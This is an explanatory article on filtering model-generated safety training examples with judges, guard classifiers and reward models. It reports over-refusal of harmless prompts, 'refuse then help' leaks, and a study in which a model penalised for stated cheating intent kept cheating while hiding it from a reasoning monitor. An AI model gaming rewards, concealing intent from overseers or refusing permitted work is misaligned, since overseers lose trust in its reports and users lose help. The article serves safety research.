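# Filtering generated safety training examples with model judges and reward models

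## Generated safety examples and the filters that sort them

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which is the longest stage of training. In later stages, known as fine-tuning, they adjust the model's behaviour with a much smaller set of examples. Some of these are safety examples, which pair a user's prompt with the response the developer wants the model to learn. That response might be a refusal to explain how to burgle a house, or ordinary help with getting rid of weeds.

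Language models now write many of the responses used in safety training. A generated safety example pairs a prompt with a response written by a model, called the generator, to teach another model how to handle a request that is risky or looks risky. Generators make mistakes, and a model trained on a mistake may learn to repeat it, so developers usually filter the examples before training. In the filter, a second model, called the scorer, gives each example a label or a number, and a rule keeps or discards the example based on that result.

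### Why models write the examples

The plainest reason to generate safety examples is cost. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) generated examples from written safety policies and presented the method as a way to avoid "heavy dependence on human-labeled data". Another reason is volume. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes the usual method. Developers start with good prompts, often written by people, ask a strong model for variations, and have the same model or another strong one write the responses. Lambert says this easily yields ten times as much data, but that filtering for quality is essential.

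People who adapt someone else's model have a further reason to generate safety examples, because fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its safety training. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful responses on one test set rose from 10.50% to 22.88%. The standard remedy is to mix the original safety examples back in, but developers rarely publish those, even when they publish the model, so Fang and colleagues had the model write substitutes.

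Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found no open dataset for teaching safety by fine-tuning, so they made one for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rephrased them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write "safe" responses, most of which were refusals. They then reviewed the responses by hand.

People can feasibly review 2,000 short responses by hand, but not many more. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a public safety dataset, WildJailbreak, with 262,000 prompt-response pairs. At one minute per pair, one reader would need more than two years of full-time work to review them all.

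### From prompt to training set

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, generated responses to harmful and benign prompts with a frozen copy of the model they wanted to make safer. Before each harmful prompt, they added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They left the benign prompts unchanged. Llama Guard 3 then labelled every response safe or unsafe. They dropped the unsafe responses, removed the added instruction from the remaining examples, and fine-tuned the model on those examples so that it would learn to refuse without the instruction.

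The share of harmful responses from the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family, fell from 38.21% to 9.63% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training examples and judged which responses were harmful, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to produce responses that Llama Guard 3 rates as safe. Lee and colleagues got nearly the same result when they filtered with a different scorer, which makes this explanation less likely, although Llama Guard 3 was still the grader.

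Lee and colleagues sampled one response per prompt. Many pipelines sample several candidates and can then keep either every candidate whose score clears a cut-off or only the best. SafeChain, an earlier project whose prompts Lee and colleagues reused, was stricter. It took five responses per prompt, kept the prompt only if all five passed, and picked one of the five at random. All of these are forms of rejection sampling. The share of candidates that pass is called the acceptance rate, and it varies with the generator. Among responses to harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 rejected 0.16% of those from the largest Qwen3 model in the main experiments and 12.86% of those from a small DeepSeek-R1-Distill model.

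Three kinds of model serve as scorers.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts with rules for scoring or labeling a response. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that reads the safety policy for the prompt's category and removes fine-tuning examples with unsafe answers.

A moderation classifier, or guard model, is trained only to label prompts or responses as harmful or not. Llama Guard 3 is an example.

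A reward model gives a response a number meant to predict how it would be rated by people or under a written policy. Lambert describes it as compressing complex, subjective human judgments into a single score.

### What counts as a bad example

Grading a response requires looking at the prompt. The refusal "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a good training example when the prompt asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, but a bad one when the prompt is "How can I kill weeds?" or "Where can I shoot a photo?", two harmless prompts that Bianchi and colleagues cite. These prompts share only the words "kill" and "shoot" with dangerous ones, and a model trained to refuse them learns to react to those words.

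*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a generator to write two new prompts on the same topic as each harmful training prompt. One is a harmful paraphrase that the model should refuse, and the other is a benign counterpart that it should answer.

Yuan and colleagues train their models to choose among three kinds of response. A direct answer is for requests that carry no material risk. A safe completion helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the dangerous part. A refusal gives a short reason and, where possible, points to something useful. Their example of a request that calls for a safe completion is a question about the most effective strategies of car thieves. The policy permits only a broad overview of commonly known methods, so the model should give that overview rather than refuse or provide a working procedure.

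Generators sometimes refuse when they should comply and sometimes comply when they should refuse. Fang and colleagues show Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel, and they count this as a failure that a guard model should catch. Under a policy that allows violent fiction, the same response would be a good training example. Unsafe responses typically made up less than 10% of the data Fang and colleagues generated.

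A generator can also refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. A filter that checks only for harm will miss this, since "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful. In Lee and colleagues' pipeline, the main protection against over-refusal was in the generation step, where they never told the generator to refuse benign prompts.

The most awkward failure is a response that refuses and then helps anyway. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that Guanaco, an open model of the time, often warned that something might be illegal, such as buying a gun without a licence, and then suggested ways to do it. Harmful content inside a response that reads as a refusal or a safe completion is a leak. Leaks are hard to handle partly because filters usually accept or reject each example as a whole. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) points out that once an example passes,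 training uses all of it, including any unsafe passage.

Definitions of refusal differ between scorers. The safety judge in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) labels a response as compliance if it refuses first and then offers generic suggestions. This is close to the refusal with alternatives that Yuan and colleagues want their models to produce. A developer who used this judge to select refusals would discard many of the best ones.

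### Kept and rejected

A filter can keep a bad example, which is called a false accept, or throw out a good one, which is called a false reject.

"False accept" and "false reject" mean the same thing in every paper, whereas the more familiar "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which class a paper treats as positive. *Shape it Up!* treats harmful as positive, so when its guard model misses 3% of an entirely harmful dataset, its false negative rate is 3%. *Refuse without Refusal* treats compliance as positive. Li and colleagues define "recall" as one minus the average rate of unsafe responses and "precision" as one minus the average rate of over-refusal. Neither definition matches the word's usual meaning in statistics.

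Suppose a generator writes 10,000 candidates, of which 500 are bad, and the scorer rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example | 8,550 (correct) | 950 (false rejects) | 9,500 |
| Bad example | 100 (false accepts) | 400 (correct) | 500 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

The filter reduces the share of bad examples from 5% of the candidates to 1.2% of what it keeps. But 950 of the 1,350 examples it rejects, or 70%, are good. There are nineteen good candidates for every bad one, so the filter rejects more good examples than bad ones even though it rejects only 10% of the good and 80% of the bad. With a worse generator that wrote 1,000 bad candidates in 10,000, the same scorer would keep a set that was 2.4% bad, and 53% of its rejects would be good.

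In the first case, the scorer gets 8,950 of 10,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 89.5%. A filter that accepted everything would be 95% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a scorer is worth using as a filter, though it is often the figure available. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic scorers with human labels on responses from reasoning models. Agreement with the human labels was 70.2% for a search for stock refusal phrases, 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, 80.9% for a judge from the HarmBench project, and 88.2% for Llama Guard. The invented scorer is roughly as accurate as the best of these, though on a different mix of good and bad responses. The *SafeChain* figures probably overstate the scorers' accuracy, because the comparison left out the 88 of 360 responses that the human labels marked "unsure".

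### What each mistake does to the trained model

False accepts teach the behaviour that the examples were supposed to prevent, and adding safety data can leave a model less safe than adding none. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks, with and without a public safety dataset, BeaverTails, as one tenth of the training mixture. The model gave harmful responses 6.28% of the time on average without safety data and 31.60% of the time with BeaverTails. The researchers blame low-quality and noisy examples that nobody had rigorously verified. BeaverTails differs from their own data in more than cleanliness, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm a 1.2% residue of bad examples would do.

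False rejects do less noticeable damage. A developer could replace good examples discarded at random by generating more, but the filter may systematically discard helpful answers to prompts that merely sound dangerous. Training without those answers could teach a model to refuse such prompts. DirectRefusal, one of the methods Lee and colleagues used for comparison, approximates the extreme case of such a training set by using immediate refusals of harmful prompts. After this training, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6% of the benign prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless questions with alarming wording, up from 5.2% before.

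Bianchi and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this in 2023, when they added between 100 and 2,000 of their safety examples to 20,000 general ones. Harmful responses began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially without a measurable loss of general ability. With 2,000, though, the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that safety gains shrink and needless refusals rise as the number of safety examples grows.

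One explanation Bianchi and colleagues gave for excessive refusals is that their training set held too few harmless but alarming prompts of the kind found in XSTest, and newer results support it. Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model on TRIDENT-Core, a set of 26,000 safety examples that contains no such prompts. The model refused 50.7% of harmless prompts, averaged over five test sets. Training on a random 2,400 of those examples lowered the rate only to 47.8%. When they instead used 2,400 examples of which half were harmless prompts that provoke refusals, the rate was 27.7%, while unsafe responses rose only to 4.4%, from 2.5% with the full set. The composition of the safety data thus affected refusals much more than its size did. Helpful answers to harmless but alarming prompts are therefore among the most valuable examples a generator can produce, but an overly cautious scorer is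 likely to discard them first.

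## Writing the acceptance rules for a model judge

A judge that checks only for harm will keep needless refusals. Acceptance rules allow it to reject them by specifying which prompts deserve an answer. The rules also describe what a bad answer would contain.

### What the judge needs to know

The judge needs the policy text for the harm category, the type of response the policy calls for on the given prompt, and a definition of a violation.

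The policy text has to cover severity as well as topic. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave their judges a two-step policy. The judge first assigns a text to a category and a severity level, and the policy then determines which combinations are unsafe. For example, the statement that women have historically faced discrimination belongs to the category for violence and hate, but the policy treats it as safe because it is neutral information and therefore low in severity. A judge working from a list of forbidden topics could easily reject it.

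*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses a content policy to define which requests are unsafe and a separate behaviour policy to set out how to respond to each kind. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more tailored. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm, for example, should get an empathetic apology that acknowledges their state of mind, but no methods. All other requests call for compliance. Vague instructions about how to respond cause problems even with human annotators. In one of the OpenAI team's experiments, some annotators favoured responses to self-harm requests that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries.

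A violation can be defined by the prompt or by the response. OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing defined it by the prompt, so the model was supposed to refuse if the user was seeking advice or instructions. Yuan and colleagues show how defining violations this way can fail. They asked o3, a model trained on refusals, two differently worded questions about how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both requested the same technical details, but the model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one. A judge that checked only whether the model refused the malicious-sounding prompt and answered the innocent-sounding one would have passed both responses.

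The test in their newer policy is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for instance by giving a procedure, troubleshooting help, sensitive data or ideas. The policy still makes one exception based on the prompt. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should decline to give even the general information that the policy otherwise allows.

For the question about car thieves from the same paper, the rules might look like this. The wording is illustrative.

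| Part of the rules | Text for the judge |
|---|---|
| Policy for the category | General information about how crimes happen is allowed. Detail that would materially help someone commit one is not. |
| Expected response | A safe completion: a broad overview of commonly known methods. |
| Violation | Steps, tools or troubleshooting for a particular method. |
| Also reject | A bare refusal, because the policy allows an overview. |
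| Exception | If the user says they want to steal a car, expect a refusal. |

*EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing how well models' behaviour fits a written set of principles, gives its judges the principles first, then the scenario, then the response. This order is meant to make the judge form a view of the scenario before it reads the response. The reason is plausible, but the order is a design choice rather than an experimental result.

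A person or model also has to decide which response to expect, and an error in that decision will affect what the filter keeps. Yuan and colleagues classified prompts as benign, dual-use (seemingly legitimate, but potentially harmful if the answer is detailed enough) or malicious. They used the classifier for evaluation and found that it was conservative, labelling as malicious some prompts that were arguably dual-use. In a filter, such a label could make the judge discard a good safe completion and keep an unnecessary refusal.

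### The filter in deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a method that bases data generation on the policy itself, and later pipelines have built on it. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, so each training example contains a prompt, reasoning and an answer.

1. OpenAI began with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
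2. It placed the relevant policy text in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and had the model generate reasoning and an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the same policy scored the results, and OpenAI filtered them on those scores.
4. OpenAI removed the policy from the surviving examples and fine-tuned the model on what was left, so that it would learn to recall the policy and reason about it unprompted.

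According to *Inside Deliberative Alignment*, Rodriguez's summary of OpenAI's paper, the complete policy was long, so each prompt included the full text for its own category and only short summaries of the others. The text defined its terms and specified which requests to allow, which to refuse and which needed a safe completion. Style guidelines described how to write each type of response. The scorer rated each example for correctness, helpfulness and compliance with the policy, and OpenAI kept only the high-scoring ones. OpenAI calls this scorer a reward model, but it worked like a judge because it was a reasoning model that received the rules as text.

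Giving the generator and the judge the same policy makes their decisions consistent, but a gap in the policy then affects both. If the text for a category omits troubleshooting, the generator may write a response that offers it, and the judge has no written rule for rejecting that response.

OpenAI reported that its o1 models, trained this way, did better than GPT-4o at refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into complying) and at answering harmless questions. This result reflects the whole method, including a later reinforcement learning stage, so it can't show how much the filter contributed.

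### Helpfulness times safety

The 2025 safe-completions work kept this filter but changed which examples it accepted. "Deliberative Alignment" instructed the generator to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues added a third option, the safe completion.

They made a larger change in the reinforcement learning that followed. In that stage, the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Yuan and colleagues used two reward models, each of which gives a number from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for borderline, less serious ones. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the response does what the user asked, and also if it serves the user's underlying needs with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. A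 good refusal can therefore earn a high *h*. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* · *s*

A definite violation scores zero, however helpful it is. Averaging the safety and helpfulness scores would instead give a maximally helpful violation 0.5, the same as a safe but completely unhelpful response.

Using *r* as a filter score loses information the filter needs, because different values of *h* and *s* can give the same product. For example, two invented responses to the car-thief question could both have *r* = 0.45. The first is vivid and useful but includes some operational detail (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5). The second is a safe but rather thin overview (*h* = 0.45, *s* = 1). A cut-off of 0.4 keeps both, a cut-off of 0.5 rejects both, and no cut-off on *r* can keep only the safe one.

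This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model can keep moving towards a response that beats both, such as a fuller overview with *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 1. A filter can only choose among existing candidates, and the model is then trained to imitate the ones it keeps. A safer design would first require a high *s* and then use *h* to choose among the remaining responses. Yuan and colleagues did something similar when they evaluated their finished models. They graded safety as 0 or 1 and helpfulness from 1 to 4, and averaged the helpfulness grades only over safe responses.

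### Narrow questions or one overall verdict

All of these judges have to weigh a long policy and come out with a score. Mu and colleagues took a different route in 2024, breaking their policy into propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it says it can't comply, that it criticises the user, or that it answers at least part of the request. A language model acting as grader answered yes or no to each, and rules combined the answers into classes. Their simplified example has these rules:

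| Class | When the model should refuse | When the model should comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses, isn't judgmental, doesn't comply | Complies and is helpful |
| Less good | Refuses but is judgmental, doesn't comply | Complies but isn't helpful |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Doesn't comply |

The table simplifies the real system, which worked with probabilities. It took the grader's probability of "yes" for each proposition, multiplied the relevant probabilities to get a score for each class, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. A weighted sum of the proposition probabilities and class scores then went into the reward for reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues didn't use the classes to filter training examples, but a filter could keep the examples classed as ideal and discard the rest.

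Their argument for narrow questions is that language models were more accurate at specific tasks, such as spotting an apology, than at rating a response against a large policy. The accuracy still depended heavily on the size of the grader:

| Grader | Mean accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.78% |
| Small | 68.05% |
| Medium | 74.84% |
| Large | 93.63% |

These graders are old, and the smallest was right less than half the time. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because Mu and colleagues hand-labelled 518 responses and used them both to tune the grading prompts and to measure accuracy.

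Errors also add up when a class depends on several propositions, as the ideal refusal in the table depends on three. If each grader's errors were independent, the large grader would get all three right 82% of the time and the medium grader 42%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, and a wrong answer about tone matters much less than a wrong answer about compliance. Even so, a proposition grader's 94% accuracy isn't directly comparable with an overall judge's 85%.

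The better reason to ask narrow questions may be that the answers record why each candidate was rejected. If a filter discards a third of its candidates, the developer can see whether those candidates complied with dangerous requests or merely lectured the user. If the developer later decides that a slightly preachy refusal is acceptable, they can change the acceptance rule without rerunning the judge. With a single verdict, they would have to change the prompt and rerun the judge, without knowing what else the new wording might affect.

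Propositions are less convenient for safe completions. An overview of how car thieves work answers part of the request, so the proposition "complies" is true, and the rule for refusals would class the response as unacceptable. The list needs another proposition, perhaps that the response contains detail that would materially help someone commit the crime. Judging whether that is true is about as hard as reaching the original verdict. Breaking up the policy still separates the easy parts, such as apologies and tone, from the hard one.

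In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. Their judge scored each example separately for safety compliance, relevance to the policy and accuracy of the reasoning, and they discarded examples with low scores. Three scores give more information than one about why an example failed, although each still requires a broad judgment.

### Rewriting what the judge accepted

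The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection produced safety training examples for Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters that anyone can download. Reflection gave a model its safety policy in the system prompt and sampled several candidates for each request, each with reasoning and an answer. A judge discarded candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. A different model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining candidates, and Reflection removed the policy before training.

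The rewrite in Reflection is meant to make the reasoning read as general thinking about safety principles rather than a recitation of the policy. A model shown a policy tends to cite it, and once the last step removes the policy, those citations refer to a text that isn't there.

But the judge approved the text before it was rewritten. A rewriting model can drop the consideration that justified a refusal, add a dangerous detail while explaining why it is dangerous, or leave reasoning that no longer leads to the answer. Reflection's description includes no second judgment after the rewrite. The obvious precaution is to run the judge after the rewrite, or both before and after it. If the rewrite is meant to change only the reasoning, a simple program can at least check that the answer is identical, word for word.

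Acceptance rules for current models are rarely published, but the same report describes those for the judge that supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge labels each response as answered, refused or pivoted, and the rule for passing depends on the request.

| Request | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Refused, pivoted |
| Harmful | Refused, pivoted | Answered |

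The judge's other inputs depend on the task. In a long conversation, the judge gets the earlier turns. When the model acts through software tools, the judge also gets the unsafe action at issue. For a jailbreak, it gets a plain version of the request that the prompt disguises. Reflection says this makes the judge more accurate when the prompt is in code or hides a harmful question among innocent ones. A filter could easily do the same, because the developer who generates a jailbreak prompt usually knows what it is meant to obtain.

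The rule has no separate entry for requests that the policy allows the model to answer in part. The judge would have to decide whether a careful overview of car theft counts as a pivot or an answer, and that decision would determine whether the example passes.

A rule against both complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones doesn't guarantee a balance between the two errors. During reinforcement learning, Reflection's safety model improved at refusing harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but got 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones. The training set had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may be part of the reason. Reflection later combined this model with one it had trained for general ability, which reversed most of the decline.

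### Whether the judge should read the reasoning

When the examples are for a reasoning model, the developer has to decide whether to show the judge the reasoning or only the answer. Rodriguez reports that in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the judge saw the reasoning during filtering but not during reinforcement learning.

The reason to show the judge the reasoning during filtering is that it is part of the training example, so the model will learn to write more like it. A polite refusal may follow several paragraphs that work out a dangerous procedure in full, and a judge that reads only the refusal will miss them.

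In reinforcement learning, there is a strong argument for hiding the model's reasoning from the judge. If reasoning that looks good earns a reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that satisfies the judge while its answers remain unsafe. The reward models of Yuan and colleagues received only the prompt and the final answer, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes hiding the reasoning from a judge that compared responses. Rewards can quickly change what a model writes. When the developers on the 2026 project tried rewarding the shortest reasoning, the model stopped reasoning altogether.

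Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when the reasoning does affect the reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat at, and penalised it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Openly stated intentions to cheat largely disappeared, but the model went on cheating, so the apparent improvement was partly concealment. They recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

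Their experiment used reinforcement learning rather than filtering. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model that writes the reasoning, based on the score. A filter selects once from text by a generator that never receives the score, so the generator can't learn what the judge rejects.

Selection could still push in the same direction. If a judge tends to reject examples in which the generating model openly considers a harmful answer before deciding against it, the trained model will learn from the remaining examples, which don't mention that possibility. The effect of one round is probably much weaker than what Baker and colleagues saw, but it should grow if the developer repeats the cycle, using each newly trained model to generate the next set.

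Reasoning can also mislead the judge by making a bad answer sound justified. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), about a model that decides when to speak in group discussions, addresses this by instructing the judge to check the reasoning as a claim against the conversation, give no credit for a good argument alone, and not count missing reasoning as a flaw. After its developers adjusted it to match human preferences, the judge agreed with the majority of a human panel on 80% of 50 cases. That figure is for the whole judge, so the contribution of these instructions is unknown.

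For a safety filter, it would make sense to have the judge assess the answer first without the reasoning, so that persuasive reasoning doesn't lead the judge to accept a bad answer. A second check could then look for dangerous detail in the reasoning, with an instruction not to reject an example merely because the reasoning mentions a harmful option.

### Whether judges follow the policy

Acceptance rules help only if the judge follows them. A language model has already learned its own notion of what is unsafe, and it might apply that notion whatever the prompt says. Two 2026 studies tested this, one by changing the policy's meaning and the other mostly by changing only its wording.

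Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. They began with a policy much like those of the large AI companies and then tried several alternatives. Under one, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, much stricter policy, any mention of a sensitive category was unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. They also ran the judges with no policy.

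Removing the policy changed the judges' accuracy, which was sometimes slightly higher without it, by no more than about two percentage points. This isn't surprising if the standard policy resembles what the judges had learned in training, but it means that good agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a judge has followed the policy's text. When the policy changed, the judges altered an average of 5% of their verdicts on a set of 779 prompts in four languages, when they should have altered more than 15%.

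When Alloula and colleagues gave the judges an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most sorted sports-related text perfectly, so the judges weren't simply bad at following instructions. But when the text was dangerous in the ordinary sense and unrelated to sport, the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong, and two of the specialised safety judges also did poorly.

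Most of the experiments had the judges classify prompts, whereas a filter for training examples has to classify responses. Alloula and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 unsafe prompts with model responses, and report consistent results there.

*Reliable to Expressive* (2026) suggests that judges fine-tuned on a single fixed set of rules get worse quickly when the rules change because they tend to memorise surface features, such as polite wording, stock refusals and apologies. This is a particular worry for moderation classifiers, but general models can also have rigid habits, as the results with Claude show.

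In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked the opposite question, whether verdicts stay the same when a policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They used records of AI agents carrying out tasks, 500 for their main judge and fewer for the others. They rewrote a safety policy by rearranging its sentences, swapping words for synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three people had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning in six respects, including scope, exceptions and strictness. Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often a judge contradicted itself when nothing had changed, and subtracted that rate from the results for the rewrites. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

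| Judge | Verdicts that differ when rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

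The first four are small, cheap models of the kind developers use to judge large numbers of examples. For three of them, equivalent rewrites changed significantly more verdicts than rerunning did. If a developer reworded a policy without changing its meaning and applied it to a hypothetical 100,000 candidates, an extra change rate of 3.5% would switch 3,500 more examples between kept and rejected than rerunning would.

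GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded than when it was simply rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, largely because 31% of its changes came from equivalent rewrites of the policy on clear-cut cases. That rating seems harsh, since ordinary inconsistency between runs could account for most of the 31%. The 6.3% of verdicts that differ between identical runs is more worrying for a filter. Running the judge more than once would help, provided the developer has a sensible way of combining the scores.

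Alloula and colleagues found judges that barely responded to a new policy, while the judges of Weng and colleagues changed up to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as expected. The most likely reason is that the policies changed in different ways. Under a lenient policy, the judge has to tolerate more of the same risks, and Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict. The judge has to abandon something its training reinforced if the policy declares all mentions of self-harm safe. Weng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts changed and in which direction, not whether each one was correct.

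A judge is most likely to fail to apply a policy where that policy is unusual. For example, a developer who permits violent fiction can say so in the judge's prompt and still lose many good examples, because the judge continues to apply the stricter standard it learned in training. Average accuracy may not reveal the problem if unusual cases are rare in the test set.

Weng and colleagues found that the best judge for one policy wasn't necessarily the best for another. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under their first policy and the most sensitive under a second. A developer therefore can't rely on published rankings and has to test judges with the policy the filter will use.

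Alloula and colleagues found one simple remedy, which was to keep the definitions but remove every reference to safety, asking the judges to sort text into class 1 and class 2 instead of safe and unsafe. With these labels, judges changed their verdicts in response to a new policy more than twice as often, though still less than they should have. The researchers warn that a judge that adapts more readily is also easier to mislead with wrong or irrelevant information.

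## Using moderation classifiers and reward models as filters

A model judge reads a written policy but doesn't always apply it. A moderation classifier learns its policy in training, so the developer doesn't have to write one, but the filter may then follow somebody else's rules. A general reward model is trained on many comparisons in which people or another model preferred one response to another, rather than on written rules. Classifiers and reward models usually take less compute to run than a large judge, but their scores are easy to misread.

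### How a classifier produces a score

Most current classifiers are language models fine-tuned to give a one-word verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for the later versions of Meta's classifier. The model takes a numbered list of harm categories, the prompt, the response, and an instruction to assess either the prompt or the response. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated.

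A language model chooses each word by first assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. These probabilities hold more information than the word itself. Suppose that for one answer to the question about car thieves, a classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.39 and everything else 0.01 (illustrative numbers). The harm score is the "unsafe" share of the first two:

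score = *p*(unsafe) / (*p*(unsafe) + *p*(safe)) = 0.60 / 0.99 ≈ 0.61

Converting a classifier's token probabilities into a harm score is easy to get wrong. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score. Taken literally, this would give a very high harm score to a response the classifier confidently called safe. *TWGuard* (2026) instead sets the harm score to 1 − *p* when the first token is "safe" with probability *p*. *Granite Guardian* (2024), about an IBM classifier that answers "Yes" or "No", adds up the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes" before comparing the two answers.

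A developer who saves only the classifier's label can't tell a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99. They can't pick out borderline examples for a person to review, and they have to rerun the classifier to change the cut-off.

The loss can be large. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures of performance for 13 classifiers. The first is F1 at a cut-off of 0.5. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. It equals 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all possible cut-offs.

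On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 89.8 on the second measure but had an F1 of only 68.9. Its scores ranked the prompts well, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for separating safe from harmful ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) supports this reading, since F1 on the same set rose to 82.8 when borderline prompts were counted as safe. Whether a score of 0.61 means a 61% chance of harm is a separate question, known as calibration.

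### What the labels cover

Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and lists which of 14 categories an unsafe text violates. The categories are useful when the developer's policy differs from Meta's. For example, one category covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice, and a developer who wants careful medical answers in the training set could ignore rejections based only on that category. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard to adapt to changes in the list of categories. In some training examples, they removed the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe".

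WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. A filter can combine these labels to keep harmless refusals of harmful prompts and harmless answers to harmless prompts. This removes needless refusals, which a harm label alone can't identify. It works less well for safe completions, because the refusal label is binary and a partial answer could reasonably get either value.

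These three labels aren't equally reliable. *WildGuard* (2024) describes building training data by instructing several models to refuse or comply with each prompt, then using GPT-4 to check what the models had done. On a sample of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 95% of the time about refusals and 92% about harmful prompts, but only 82% about harmful responses. The test set's annotators also agreed with each other least about harmful responses, the label a safety filter depends on most.

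Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy. This content counts as unsafe under a strict reading and safe under a loose one. For responses, the classifier also labels whether the model refused.

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", records disagreement between classifiers rather than between people. Its developers split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, making one stricter than the other by varying the proportion of safe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and an example became controversial if the strict and lenient classifiers disagreed on it. In effect, the label marks a band around the cut-off between safe and unsafe, so a developer can choose between two cut-offs by counting controversial examples as either safe or unsafe, without needing token probabilities.

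The choice between the strict and loose readings affects F1 less for responses than for prompts. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 under the strict reading and 76.0 under the loose one. On response sets, the biggest gap is 6.3 points (70.5 versus 64.2), and most are under two points.

### How accurate classifiers are on responses

The Qwen3Guard report compares classifiers on seven sets of English responses. One set contains both reasoning and answers from reasoning models, so its results are more relevant to a developer whose training examples include reasoning.

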